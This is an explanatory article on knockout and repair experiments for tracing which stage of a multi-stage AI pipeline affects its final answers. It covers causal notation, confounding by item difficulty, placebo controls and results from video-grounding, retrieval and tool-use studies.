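# Knockout and repair experiments: testing whether an earlier stage of an AI pipeline affects its final output

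## Stages, interventions and the two experiments

Knockout and repair experiments test whether an earlier part of an AI system affects the system's final output. They apply to systems that work in steps, where one part finds evidence, another reads it and a third writes the answer. In a knockout, a researcher removes one part's output or replaces it with something uninformative, then reruns all the later parts. In a repair, the researcher replaces that output with the correct result and reruns the later parts. These experiments can help engineers with limited time decide which part to work on, because a wrong final answer does not by itself show which part went wrong.

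### Pipelines and stages

A pipeline is a system in which the output of one part is the input of the next. A stage is a part whose output a researcher can read and overwrite. Upstream means earlier in the pipeline and downstream means later.

*Beneath the Scores* (Gong, Sun and Liu, 2026) studies AI agents that answer questions about long videos in three stages. Grounding picks the relevant stretch of video, watching extracts visual evidence from it, and reasoning turns the evidence into an answer. Other pipelines pass text from stage to stage. *Re-derivability Decides What a Staged Agent Pipeline Recovers After an Upstream Fault* (Bu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) splits arithmetic word problems among four language-model agents. The first extracts the facts, the second sets up the calculation, the third computes the answer, and the fourth formats it. *Diagnosis Is Not Prescription* (Yoon and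 Kim, 2026) examines a customer-service agent with four parts: a query rewriter, a planner, a router that picks which software tool to call, and a response generator.

A researcher can overwrite a stage's output only where that output passes from one part of the pipeline to the next. In the video agents, grounding outputs a time window, which is easy to replace, but Gong and colleagues had to intervene differently in each of their three systems. In VideoMind, they gave the answering component a window they had chosen instead of the predicted one. In EVA, which requests windows as it runs, they restricted the requests to their chosen window. Video-R1 has no separate grounding part, so they controlled which frames it received. This let them set a window for Video-R1, but there was no predicted window to compare it with.

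The effect of overwriting a message also depends on what else the downstream stages receive. In the strict version of the arithmetic pipeline, every stage after the first gets only its predecessor's message. If a later stage also received the original problem, it could work around a bad message, and overwriting the message would change the final output less.

### The do notation and the effect of a stage

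An intervention sets a stage's output to a chosen value, whatever the stage would have produced. The usual notation, do(M = v), comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl and means setting the output of stage M to v. Pearl and Bareinboim (2015), in *External Validity*, define the operation as replacing the function that normally determines a variable with a constant and leaving the rest of the model unchanged. Yoon and Kim apply this to pipelines, where do(M = v) overwrites one module's output and reruns the modules downstream.

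Hardt and Recht (2021), in *Patterns, predictions, and actions*, explain the operation as replacing one assignment with another, which is easy to picture if the arithmetic pipeline is a short program:

```
facts       = extract(problem)
calculation = set_up(facts)
result      = compute(calculation)
answer      = format(result)
```

Suppose the problem asks how many pens there are in 12 boxes of 8, and the second line yields "12 × 8". The intervention do(set_up = "12 + 8") replaces that line with `calculation = "12 + 8"`. The other three lines stay the same, and a competent computing stage now gets 20 instead of 96. The extracted facts no longer affect the calculation, because the researcher has set it directly. This differs from selecting runs where the stage happened to write "12 + 8", since the problems in those runs may be unusually confusing.

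The size of an intervention's effect depends on what one compares it with. Let Y be the outcome of a run, with Y = 1 for a correct final answer and Y = 0 for a wrong one. For a single item x (one question, problem or task), the effect of setting stage M to v instead of w is

Y(x, do(M = v)) − Y(x, do(M = w)).

The two runs share the item, the models, the prompts and everything upstream of M. Everything downstream may differ a great deal, but any difference should come from setting M to v instead of w. The run after the minus sign is the reference condition. Often w is what the stage produced on its own, so the reference condition is the system running normally. The effect on one item is +1 if the intervention turns a wrong answer into a right one, −1 if it does the opposite, and 0 if correctness doesn't change. It includes everything that follows from overwriting the value, by whatever route.

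A stage can be as small as a single step in an agent's written reasoning. *Project Ariadne* (2026) applies the do notation to such steps. Its method replaces one step with a thought that contradicts it, then has the agent generate the later steps again.

### Why researchers report averages

In medicine, nobody can compute such a difference for a single patient. Van Buuren, in *Problem of causal inference*, gives the example of Joyce, who receives the standard treatment and lives another four years. With the new surgery, she would have died after one, but her doctors never observe that because she gets only one of the treatments. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference, following Holland's *Statistics and Causal Inference* (1986). They usually get around it by randomly assigning treatments to many people and comparing group averages. *The Digital Twin Counterfactual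 Framework* (2026) points out that the average effect is popular because it is the easiest quantity to estimate, and that it doesn't show how many individuals a treatment harms.

A pipeline is much easier to test than a patient, because a researcher can run the same item twice. Some studies work with single items. *CausalFlow* (2026), for example, starts from one failed run, replaces one step, re-executes the later steps and checks whether the run now succeeds.

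A single item is hard to trust because its answer can change by chance. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, and repeated runs can differ even at temperature zero, the setting meant to remove this randomness. Bu and colleagues re-ran unchanged conditions on one of their models at temperature zero and found disagreement with the original runs on up to 4 of 120 items. One answer that changes after an intervention might therefore have changed anyway, but re-run noise of that size cannot account for forty changed answers.

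So researchers average the item effects, as Gong and colleagues do over questions and Yoon and Kim over tasks. With right-or-wrong scoring the average has a simple form:

average effect = (answers gained − answers lost) / number of items.

If an intervention on 100 items corrects 20 wrong answers and spoils 3 right ones, its average effect is +17 percentage points. An intervention that corrects 17 and spoils none has the same average. A pipeline study can report gains and losses separately because it can run every item under both conditions, which a medical trial cannot do with its patients. Re-run noise inflates both counts, so a few losses don't necessarily mean the intervention did harm.

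### Knockout and repair on one item

The videos that Gong and colleagues used had a median length of 26 minutes, and the median stretch containing the evidence for a question was 10 seconds, or 0.64% of the video. For example, one such video might show a cooking class, and the question might be which spice the cook adds after the onions. The cook adds cumin between 14:05 and 14:15.

**Knockout.** Suppose the grounding stage finds the right ten seconds and the agent correctly answers "cumin". The researcher replaces that window with a ten-second window from a random place in the video, then re-runs the watching and reasoning stages. A random window of that length overlaps the right one only about 1.3% of the time, so it will almost certainly hold nothing useful. If the agent now answers "paprika", the effect on this item is −1 and, chance aside, the correct answer depended on the grounding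 stage's window. If it still answers "cumin", the window made no difference to the answer in this run. The agent may have guessed correctly or found the information elsewhere.

**Repair.** Now suppose grounding had picked 3:20 to 3:30, when the cook was washing vegetables, and the agent answered "paprika". The researcher replaces the window with 14:05 to 14:15 and re-runs the same two stages. If the answer becomes "cumin", the effect is +1, which shows that the rest of the pipeline could produce the correct answer when given the right window. If the answer stays wrong, a correct window was not enough on this item.

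The oracle is the source of the correct output in a repair. Gong and colleagues used human annotations, which mark the evidence for each question. Yoon and Kim used a stronger language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to write the output each module should have produced.

Yoon and Kim also scored their runs on a graded scale instead of as right or wrong. A language model rated how severely each module had failed, from 0 up to but not including 1, and they combined the ratings into a failure index F = −Σ log(1 − severity). The index is zero when no module has failed and rises steeply as any one severity rating approaches 1. Their measure for a module is F in the original run minus F after the repair, averaged over 500 tasks. A positive value means that the correct output improved the agent's behavior.

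When test items are scored right or wrong, the two experiments affect the scores of different items. Leaving lucky guesses aside, a knockout can only turn right answers wrong, and a repair can only turn wrong answers right. A knockout therefore measures how much the system relies on a stage's current output, while a repair measures the stage's headroom, which is the gain in final performance from replacing its output with the oracle's. A stage that already works almost perfectly may show a large loss in a knockout and no headroom.

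The word knockout comes from genetics, where biologists disable a gene and learn its function from what then goes wrong. Mario Capecchi, Martin Evans and Oliver Smithies won a Nobel Prize for the methods that made this routine in mice, according to the Nobel Prize's *Gene modification in mice* (2007). The counterpart of repair is the rescue experiment. Researchers put the normal gene back into the mutant, and if the normal traits return, the gene was presumably responsible, according to *Applications of Transgenic and Knockout Mice in Alcohol Research*. This restores something the experimenters removed, whereas a repair corrects the system's own error. The moss experiment in *Conditional genetic screen in Physcomitrella patens reveals a novel microtubule depolymerizing-end-tracking protein* is closer to a repair. Biologists replaced a faulty stretch of DNA with the normal sequence, and the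 plant's growth defect disappeared.

### Ng's error analysis and ablative analysis

Both designs have long been part of machine-learning teaching. Ng's Stanford slides, *Advice for applying Machine Learning*, present them one after the other. "Error analysis" is meant to explain the difference between current and perfect performance, and "ablative analysis" the difference between some much poorer baseline and current performance. Ng made up the numbers, and describes the face-recognition example as artificial in one version of the slides and contrived in another.

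The error analysis concerns a pipeline that identifies a person from a photograph. The pipeline removes the background, finds the face, marks out the eyes, nose and mouth, and passes these features to a logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, which names the person. Ng plugs in the ground truth for each component and notes how accuracy changes. Wu's *Advice on Applying ML*, adapted from the same slides, states that the ground truth replaces the component's output, so each replacement is an intervention in the sense used here.

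| Ground truth supplied for | Accuracy | Change from row above |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (overall system) | 85% | |
| Background removal | 85.1% | +0.1 |
| Face detection | 91% | +5.9 |
| Eyes | 95% | +4 |
| Nose | 96% | +1 |
| Mouth | 97% | +1 |
| Logistic regression | 100% | +3 |

The replacements accumulate, so the 91% row has correct backgrounds as well as correct faces. The slides leave this unclear, and their final row would show 100% either way, because the correct output of the last component is the person's name. In the Stanford University transcript of the lecture, however, Ng supplies the ground truth for "one component through the other" until accuracy reaches 100%, and he reads the face-detection result as a jump from 85.1% to 91%, not from 85%.

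The gain of 5.9 points is thus what correct face detection adds when background removal is already perfect. Repairing face detection alone, while keeping the system's own background removal, might add more or less. An advantage of accumulating the repairs is that the six changes add up to exactly the 15 points that separate the system from perfection. If the two parts interact only slightly, Ng's practical conclusions hold either way. Better face detection might be worth about 6 points, and better background removal is probably a waste of time. Ng (2018) later recommended the same kind of analysis in *Machine Learning Yearning*, under the name "error analysis by parts", for deciding which part of a pipeline to improve.

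The ablative analysis is of a spam filter that uses logistic regression, to which an engineer has added six groups of features. Together, these features raise the filter's score from 94% to 99.9%.

| Features removed | Accuracy | Change from row above |
|---|---|---|
| None (overall system) | 99.9% | |
| Spelling correction | 99.0% | −0.9 |
| Sender host | 98.9% | −0.1 |
| Email header | 98.9% | 0 |
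| Email text parser | 95% | −3.9 |
| Javascript parser | 94.5% | −0.5 |
| Features from images | 94.0% | −0.5 |

Here the slides show that the removals are cumulative, because the last row equals the baseline with no added features. The text parser accounts for most of the improvement. In the transcript, Ng says that removing the sender-host features lowers accuracy from 99.9% to 98.9%, but the first figure looks like a slip. The row above is 99.0%, and a loss of 0.1 points fits much better with Ng's suggestion that an engineer could drop these features to save computing time.

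The spam filter is only a loose model for a knockout, because its features all feed one classifier side by side and don't form a chain of stages. The engineer also seems to retrain the classifier after removing features, since the bottom row is the accuracy of a plain logistic regression, presumably trained without the extra features. A knockout reruns the downstream stages unchanged. With retraining, the experiment shows how well a system could perform if built without the part. The resulting drop in performance may be much smaller than the drop when the part fails in an existing system.

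A student asked Ng whether removing the features in another order would give the same results, and Ng said there was no guarantee. Ng also mentioned a common variant in which the engineer removes one part and puts it back before removing the next. Each run is then compared with the full system. Yoon and Kim's repairs likewise replace one module's output at a time and compare the result with the original run.

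## Why stage scores that track final accuracy do not show an effect

A researcher can score a stage separately, without intervening, and check whether good stage outputs go together with correct final answers. They usually do. *Moment-Video* (2026) tests models on brief events in videos. Accuracy was 12.8 to 15.6 percentage points higher on questions where a model had located all the necessary events, though these were at most 30 of the 300 questions. Gong and colleagues found a similar gap for VideoMind on 3,000 questions. It answered 44.9% correctly when its time window overlapped reasonably with the annotated one and 34.6% when it didn't.

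The questions where grounding succeeds may also be easier in other ways, and the system might have answered them correctly with any window, so higher accuracy on these questions does not show that better grounding would raise accuracy by 10 points or more.

### Item difficulty as a common cause

Confounding occurs when a third factor affects two things and so creates an association between them. In pipelines, that factor is often the item's difficulty.

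Suppose a pipeline's final answer ignores the grounding stage. A researcher tests the pipeline on 200 questions, half easy and half hard. Grounding and the final answer are each right on 90% of the easy questions and 30% of the hard ones. Among questions of equal difficulty, whether grounding is right is unrelated to whether the final answer is right.

| Questions | Number | Final answer right | Accuracy |
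|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, grounding right | 90 | 81 | 90% |
| Easy, grounding wrong | 10 | 9 | 90% |
| Hard, grounding right | 30 | 9 | 30% |
| Hard, grounding wrong | 70 | 21 | 30% |
| All, grounding right | 120 | 90 | 75% |
| All, grounding wrong | 80 | 30 | 37.5% |

The final answer is right twice as often when grounding is right, even though grounding has no effect on it. The 37.5-point gap arises because 90 of the 120 questions with correct grounding are easy, compared with 10 of the 80 with wrong grounding.

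Now suppose the researcher overwrites the grounding output on all 200 questions, once with the correct window and once with a wrong one. In both runs, the system correctly answers 90 of the 100 easy questions and 30 of the 100 hard ones, so accuracy is 60% each time and the measured effect is zero. Difficulty still affects the final answer, but it no longer affects whether the window is right, because the researcher decides that.

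*Mathematical Reasoning via Intervention-Based Time-Series Causal Discovery* (2026) gives a formula for this error in a related setting, where harder problems make a model less likely to use a mathematical concept and less likely to answer correctly. For a pipeline, let m be 1 when the stage is right and 0 otherwise, let p be the chance of a correct final answer, and let D be difficulty. Then

observed gap = true effect + [Cov(m, D) / Var(m)] × (change in p per unit of D).

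In the example, D is 1 for hard questions and 0 for easy ones. The covariance of m and D is 0.15 − 0.6 × 0.5 = −0.15, the variance of m is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, and p falls by 0.6 from easy to hard. The second term is therefore (−0.15 / 0.24) × (−0.6) = 0.375, which is the entire gap. When the researcher runs every question with both windows, the covariance is zero, so the second term is also zero.

Comparing only questions of equal difficulty would avoid the error without an intervention, but datasets seldom come with a good measure of difficulty. In *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, Pan and Pan (2026) gave language models arithmetic tasks, and then versions of the same tasks with one intermediate value changed. GLM-5.3 solved 50.7% of the changed tasks overall, but 58.1% of those whose original version it had solved. As a measure of difficulty,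 Pan and Pan counted the operations they could have changed in each task. This count accounted for 42.8% of the 7.4-point gap, and for 21.9% of a similar gap in a DeepSeek model. The rest of each gap remained among tasks with the same count, and Pan and Pan do not attribute it to any cause. Correcting for a visible feature such as the number of steps can therefore leave most of an association in place.

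This result also matters for choosing the items in an intervention study. If a knockout is run only on items the pipeline originally answered correctly, its average effect may differ from the average over all items, because those items tend to be easier. Restricting the items this way may seem efficient because a knockout mostly spoils answers that were right.

### Evidence from text retrieval

The same problem arises in retrieval-augmented generation, where a system searches a document collection and a language model writes an answer from the results. *Beyond Relevance* (Samuel, Yates and colleagues, 2026) compared how much of the necessary information the retrieved documents covered with how much the answer covered. Its best retrieval score correlated with answer coverage at 0.26 to 0.56, depending on the pipeline and benchmark. These correlations pool many topics, and a hard topic could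 lower both scores even if retrieval coverage did not affect the answer.

Ghosh, Mukhopadhyay and Chatterjee (2026), in *Assessing the Downstream Utility of Evidence-Aware Retrieval in RAG*, removed differences between topics by comparing 11 retrieval systems within each of 18 topics. They then tried to predict answer quality on a held-out topic. All 60 linear models did worse than guessing the average. They used different data and scores from Samuel and colleagues, so their result doesn't prove that topic difficulty produced the earlier correlations.

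Samuel and colleagues also report results that topic difficulty cannot explain. They connected 15 retrieval systems to the same answering pipelines and averaged each system's scores over the same topics, which is close to intervening on the retrieval stage. On one benchmark, the correlation between retrieval scores and final scores was 0.81 for a simple pipeline and 0.29 for one that searches repeatedly to fill gaps. Retrieval quality probably mattered in the simple pipeline, and the repeated searches may have made up for weaker retrieval in the second.

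Ghosh and colleagues intervened more directly by filtering out passages that didn't help answer the question. As a control, they removed similar passages at random. When the language model Qwen3-30B judged the answers, the share of vital facts they fully covered rose 2.9 points more with filtering than with the control. When Claude Sonnet 5 judged the same answers, there was no difference. An intervention rules out confounding by difficulty, but its result is only as reliable as the measure of final performance.

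### Why a recorded run is not enough

*Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) argues more generally that a score based only on a system's original run cannot show whether its answer depended on the evidence. For any such run, one can construct two agents that take the same steps and give the same answer on the original evidence. If the evidence changes, one agent changes its answer to match and the other keeps its old answer. Both agents must still get the same score, because their original runs are identical.

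Averages over many runs can show that a stage affects the answer only if the researcher assumes that nothing unmeasured affects both, and the researcher cannot confirm that assumption from the recorded runs. *Breaking the Chain* (2026) gives an example of misleading agreement. On two datasets, the intermediate structures that language models produced, such as completed grading rubrics, largely agreed with their final answers. The agreement weakened when the researchers edited the structures and had the models continue from the edited versions.

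### Five time windows on the same questions

Gong and colleagues first compared scores from separate benchmarks, but the scores did not clearly show which stage was at fault. Among five models, EVA had the highest accuracy on CG-Bench, a benchmark of questions about long videos, and on a set of LVBench questions about visual observation. But on a third benchmark, VideoHallucer, it answered only 45.8% of the hallucination questions correctly, compared with 64.6% for VideoMind. Each benchmark has its own videos and questions, so differences between the scores could be due to the data as much as the stages.

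They then ran interventions on one set of 2,522 CG-Bench questions about 227 videos. They chose videos with at least one question in CG-Bench's hallucination category. That category supplied 444 of the questions, and eleven others supplied the remaining 2,078. Across all experiments, they made 60,008 runs with EVA, VideoMind and Video-R1.

Each system answered every question with the correct window, with a random window of the same length, and with the whole video. EVA and VideoMind also answered with their own chosen windows. In an off-target condition, the researchers placed a window as long as the correct one in the longest stretch of video that contained no evidence.

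| What the system was shown | EVA | VideoMind | Video-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct window | 46.6% | 49.3% | 47.2% |
| System's own window | 34.1% | 35.9% | – |
| Random window | 29.0% | 31.4% | 30.6% |
| Off-target window | 27.2% | 30.6% | 30.7% |
| Whole video | 27.0% | 34.8% | 33.3% |

The correct window beat the random one by 17.6 points for EVA, 17.9 for VideoMind and 16.6 for Video-R1. The 95% intervals for these gaps all lie between 14.5 and 20.2 points. Every row of the table covers the same questions, so differences in question difficulty cannot explain the gaps. The off-target windows served as a check, since they should do no better than random ones, which rarely contain the evidence either. The off-target and random results were close.

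About three in ten answers were right even with a random window. In a purely observational analysis, some of these answers would count as successes of the grounding stage because its window was also right.

For the two systems with their own windows, the gap has two parts:

correct − random = (own − random) + (correct − own).

The own-minus-random part is what the system would lose in a knockout that replaced its window with a random one. It is 5.0 points for EVA and 4.5 for VideoMind. The correct-minus-own part is what the system would gain from a repair, or the stage's headroom. It is 12.5 points for EVA and 13.4 for VideoMind. EVA's two parts add up to its total of 17.6, apart from rounding. The grounding stages therefore achieved about a quarter of the possible gain over a random window, 28% for EVA and 25% for VideoMind.

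Replacing the models' own windows with correct ones removed only about a fifth of their errors. EVA's error rate fell from 65.9% to 53.4%, and VideoMind's fell from 64.1% to 50.7%. This supports a weaker claim than Gong and colleagues' conclusion that grounding is the dominant source of error. The remaining errors may come from the later stages, from annotations that miss part of the evidence, or from questions that are too hard for these models.

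### The whole video as the reference condition

The contribution of the grounding stage looks different when the reference condition is the whole video.

| Gain from the system's own window over | EVA | VideoMind |
|---|---|---|
| A random window | +5.0 | +4.5 |
| The whole video | +7.1 | +1.1 |

The two grounding stages seem about equally useful when compared with random windows, but when compared with the whole video, EVA's looks clearly useful and VideoMind's adds almost nothing. A random window has the same length as the selected one and differs only in its place in the video, so that comparison isolates the value of choosing the right place. The whole video is closer to what a system without a grounding stage would see, so that comparison suits an engineer deciding whether to include one.

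The whole-video results also depend on how well a system handles a whole video as input. When the researchers gave EVA the whole video instead of letting it choose frames, it refused to answer 20% of the questions. A follow-up prompt telling it to answer cut refusals to 4%. Without that prompt, many refusals would have counted as wrong answers, making EVA's windows look even more valuable. Some of the 7.1 points may still reflect EVA's difficulty with an unfamiliar format.

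The advantage of the correct window over the whole video, which was 19.6 points for EVA, 14.5 for VideoMind and 13.9 for Video-R1, might come largely from the closer spacing of the frames. Gong and colleagues tried budgets of 16, 32 and 64 frames in part of their study. Thirty-two frames spread evenly over a 26-minute video are about 49 seconds apart, so ten seconds of evidence could easily fall between two of them. A short window around the evidence avoids this problem.

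A separate experiment suggests that spacing is not the whole explanation. In *Where to Look Matters*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested three sizes of the vision-language model Qwen3.5 on 1,000 CG-Bench questions, with up to 1,024 frames per video. With 1,024 frames, a 26-minute video has one every 1.5 seconds, so ten seconds of evidence would appear in six or seven frames. The models still scored 13.3 to 15.0 points higher with the correct window, which contained 68 frames on average. The evidence was probably in their input in both conditions, so the irrelevant frames seem to have lowered their accuracy.

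How much grounding helps also depends on the videos. On a benchmark with shorter videos, Gong and colleagues found that neither EVA nor VideoMind did better with the windows it selected than with the whole video. This may be because a short video needs little narrowing.

### Widened windows

To find out how precise a window has to be, Gong and colleagues widened the correct window around its center on 300 questions.

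| Width relative to the correct window | EVA | VideoMind | Video-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 45.7% | 50.3% | 46.7% |
| 4 times | 46.7% | 46.7% | 44.3% |
| 8 times | 43.3% | 46.0% | 45.0% |
| 16 times | 38.7% | 45.3% | 39.3% |

The paper concludes that widening the windows up to eight times causes essentially no loss of accuracy and that only the widest windows reduce it. The data fit this but don't rule out a modest loss, since each figure is uncertain by roughly five points either way. VideoMind's accuracy drops by about four points between double and eightfold width and then hardly changes. Even so, all the widened windows gave higher accuracy than the systems' own windows did on the full set of questions. Finding the right part of the video evidently matters much more than marking its exact start and end.

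This is a problem for the usual grounding score, intersection over union, which divides the length the chosen and correct windows share by the total length they cover. A window that contains all the evidence but is eight times as long as the correct one scores 1/8, while a window that contains none of it scores 0. These scores are close, even though the first window is nearly as useful as the correct one and the second is useless.

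The weakness of the score may also explain why VideoMind's observed gap of 10.3 points is smaller than the 17.9-point effect of using the correct window instead of a random one, even though confounding by difficulty would normally widen the observed gap. The analysis that produced the observed gap counted grounding as a failure whenever the score was below 0.1. A window more than ten times too long scores below 0.1 even if it contains all the evidence. If many windows in the "failed" group were like this, they would have raised that group's accuracy and narrowed the gap. An observed gap can therefore understate a stage's effect as well as overstate it.

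### Missing and misleading frames

Gong and colleagues also gave the systems the correct window but altered some of its frames. In one condition they dropped the frames. In the other they replaced them with frames from at least 60 seconds away in the same video, keeping the original time labels so that the false evidence looked genuine.

| Frames altered | EVA | VideoMind | Video-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
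| None | 43.2% | 49.5% | 46.5% |
| 25% missing | 46.7% | 50.0% | 48.0% |
| 25% replaced | 42.7% | 50.3% | 45.0% |
| 50% missing | 41.0% | 45.3% | 47.2% |
| 50% replaced | 40.7% | 45.5% | 41.2% |
| 75% missing | 40.3% | 45.7% | 43.7% |
| 75% replaced | 39.3% | 43.0% | 41.0% |

The rows for 0% and 50% cover 600 questions and the others cover 300, so some differences between rows come from the different sets of questions. A paired comparison on the same 300 questions avoids this. Dropping three quarters of the frames lowered EVA's accuracy by 5.7 points and Video-R1's by 1.7, and both 95% intervals include zero. Replacing three quarters of the frames lowered EVA's accuracy by 6.7 points (95% interval 1.0 to 12.6) and Video-R1's by 4.3 (0.0 to 8.9).

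Gong and colleagues infer that wrong evidence does more harm than missing evidence. The case is fairly good for Video-R1, which scored six points lower with half its frames replaced than with half missing. EVA's losses with three quarters of its frames missing and with three quarters replaced differ by only one point. VideoMind scored the same with half its frames missing or replaced, but 2.7 points lower with three quarters replaced than with three quarters missing. Wrong frames may do more harm than missing ones, but these results don't establish that for all three systems.

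They also report that grounding has roughly four times the effect of corrupting what the systems watch, because altering half the frames changed accuracy by at most about five points. But the two interventions differ greatly in strength, since a random window usually removes all of the evidence and the altered windows kept half of it. Changing the frames also alters the watching stage's input, not its output. An agent that saw the right frames and misread them would be making a watching error, and the experiment doesn't measure how often that happens or how much it lowers accuracy.

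### Whether stage scores predict sensitivity

The last part of the study tests whether existing scores can replace an intervention. Gong and colleagues define a question's sensitivity to grounding as the result with the correct window minus the result with a random one. The average sensitivity over all questions is the gap of 17 to 18 points found earlier.

For EVA and VideoMind, grounding quality on each question was the share of frames that showed the annotated evidence. Questions with better grounding were more likely to have correct answers. But answers to questions with good grounding were about as likely to depend on the window as answers to questions with poor grounding.

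The average effect can still be large. A system may do well at grounding some questions that it could have answered anyway, and badly at grounding others whose answers depend entirely on the window. The grounding score measures the quality of the window, while sensitivity measures how much the rest of the pipeline depends on that window.

Sensitivity also differs from headroom, since a repair adds nothing where the system's own window is already correct. A low grounding score can therefore help an engineer find questions where a repair might work, but the engineer cannot tell from the score which of those answers would change.

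Improving a stage can still raise final accuracy even when its score is already high. In *Agentic Very Long Video Understanding* (2026), a visual search tool had high recall, meaning it seldom missed the relevant moments, but the system using only that tool answered 34.6% of questions correctly. When the system was given the correct moments, accuracy reached 68.7%. It was also given audio in that test, so finding the moments more accurately accounts for only part of the difference. But recall doesn't measure how much irrelevant material comes along with the right moments, and that material can hurt the final answer.

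Gong and colleagues repeated their audit for whole systems. They ran each of the three systems with 16, 32 and 64 frames and measured the sensitivity of these nine configurations on 400 questions. Sensitivity ranged from 11.5 points for Video-R1 with 16 frames to 17.8 for EVA with 32. Its rank correlations with five scores from existing benchmarks were between −0.17 and +0.25, and none differed detectably from zero.

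This result is much weaker than the one for individual questions. With only nine configurations, the intervals are wide enough to include strong relationships in either direction (for the LVBench score, −0.86 to +0.79). The differences in sensitivity between configurations are also small relative to the uncertainty of each measurement, so even a good score would have had little variation to predict. None of the five scores measures how well a system's window overlaps the correct one, so the audit of whole systems does not test the standard grounding score.

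An intervention with a known effect can also be used to check a score. Gong and colleagues applied DR.V, a method that checks the claims in an answer against the video, to CG-Bench answers. Replacing a random window with the correct one raised accuracy by about 17 points, but the hallucination rate DR.V measured stayed near 100%. They suspect that long answers contain so many claims, and DR.V checks so few frames, that it almost always finds an unsupported claim. DR.V did separate the systems on the benchmark it was designed for.

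Gong and colleagues tested only one checkpoint (trained version) of each system, so the differences between EVA, VideoMind and Video-R1 may come from their training rather than from how they divide the work into stages. For the 11% of questions with evidence in several separate places, the "correct" window was a single stretch covering all of those places. Such a window can include a lot of irrelevant video, so the study may underestimate what exact grounding would achieve on those questions.

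## Knockout: what replaces the removed output

A researcher who removes a stage's output has to give the next stage something in its place, even if that is only an empty message. In the video experiments it was a random time window. The replacement can have effects of its own, so the argument from a knockout rests on three premises:

1. The replacement removes the stage's information and does nothing else.
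2. The downstream stages handle the replacement as ordinary input.
3. Performance drops by more than it would after any edit of that size.

If all three hold, the stage's output affected the final result. If one fails, the pipeline may still do worse, but possibly for another reason.

### Removing information and nothing else

A replacement may leave some of the information behind. Suppose a researcher deletes "Ridley Scott" from a passage but leaves "Scott" in the next sentence. A model can probably still name the director, so the knockout understates how much the passage mattered.

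A replacement may also introduce information, which usually makes the drop too large. *Ablation-Corrected Evaluation of Attribution Maps in Echocardiographic Ejection-Fraction Models* (2026) deals with models that estimate from ultrasound videos how much of its blood the heart pumps out with each beat. One could black out the ventricle to test whether a model uses it, but a black patch in an ultrasound image is a signal in its own right. The study instead fills the region with pixels sampled from elsewhere in the scan, which preserves the typical brightness and destroys the shape. It then does the same to another region of equal area, and calculates

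effect = |estimate without the ventricle − original estimate| − |estimate without the other region − original estimate|.

The subtraction takes out whatever change comes from pasting in pixels.

Replacing an output removes its original information, which Li and Janson (2024) call "deletion" in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*. The replacement may also bring in new information, whose effect they call "spoofing". A knockout should measure only deletion.

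### Handling the replacement as ordinary input

Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use*, tested six models that can zoom in on part of an image before answering a question about it. They replaced every zoomed-in view with something else. On a benchmark of 191 questions, three of the models' scores changed by less than three percentage points, while the other three models did much worse.

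| View returned | Qwen3-VL-8B | Qwen3-VL-4B | Mini-o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The requested view | 91.1% | 86.4% | 87.8% |
| Another part of the image | 30.4% | 38.2% | 23.6% |
| Noise | 28.8% | 48.7% | 20.4% |
| Blank | 61.8% | 53.9% | 13.6% |

Noise and a blank view contain equally little evidence, yet Qwen3-VL-8B scored 33 points higher with the blank view than with noise. In one example, it treated the blank view as a technical fault and answered from the original image. Mini-o3 did worst with blank views.

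Much of the drop came from how the models responded to the replacement. When a view didn't match their request, they often made another, and many runs reached the limit of 12 requests without giving an answer. When Qwen3-VL-8B received the wrong part of the image, its average number of requests rose from 1.1 to 6.5. When the researchers repeated this test but forced an answer at the limit, Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy rose from 30.4% to 73.0%, so about 70% of its original drop had come from unfinished runs. For Mini-o3, forced answers recovered only 13 of the 64 points lost.

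Even 73.0% is lower than the 84.2% that Qwen3-VL-8B scored without zooming. The wrong views seem to have misled or distracted the model. The 7-point gap between 84.2% and 91.1% is therefore a better measure of what the zoom tool contributes than the 61-point drop in the knockout.

The same problem can affect any model that wasn't built to handle missing input. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) calls the resulting distortion missingness bias. It proposes correcting the model's output scores with an adjustment fitted to pairs of predictions from intact and altered inputs. For a pipeline, a simpler first check is to count refusals, repeated requests and missing answers with and without the knockout.

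### Comparing the drop with a placebo

A placebo is an edit that has the same size and form as the knockout but leaves the relevant information in place. It shows how much performance changes when a researcher edits something unimportant.

Some answers change when the later steps are rerun, even without an edit. AlHamidi, Khanbayov and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Sensitivity Is Not Repairability*, scrambled the frames that a video agent had retrieved, preserving their layout but destroying recognizable shapes. They then reran the later steps on 1,258 questions. The answer changed in 63.9% of these reruns, but also in 34.6% of reruns with the frames intact. The difference is 29.3 points, less than half of the rate for scrambled frames. Much of the change with intact frames came from a component that describes the frames in words and produced a new description each time.

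AlHamidi and colleagues call the intact rerun a sham. It controls for variation between reruns but not for the effect of editing, because it leaves the frames untouched. Scrambled frames look unlike any real video, so some of the 29.3 points could reflect the agent's reaction to strange images. Scrambling the same number of irrelevant frames would test that.

A good placebo can be hard to construct. *Does Document Structure Help Dense Retrieval?* (2026) examines whether adding section headings to passages helps a search system find them. Its placebo adds real headings from other documents, matched for format, depth and length. These headings contain no information about the passage, but they may suggest a wrong topic. If so, the placebo makes passages harder to find, and the comparison overstates how much the correct headings help.

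### Kinds of replacement

Different replacements answer different questions about a stage.

| Replacement | Question it answers | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Empty output | How well does the rest of the pipeline do with nothing from this stage? | Later stages may refuse, retry or fail |
| Mask token | Does this particular word or phrase matter? | The model may react to the token itself |
| Fixed uninformative line | How well does the pipeline do with a valid message that has no content? | The wording may discourage an answer |
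| Output from another item | Does it matter that the output belongs to this item? | It may point to a wrong answer |
| Plausible but wrong content | How much harm could an error at this stage do? | The drop includes the effect of the false information |

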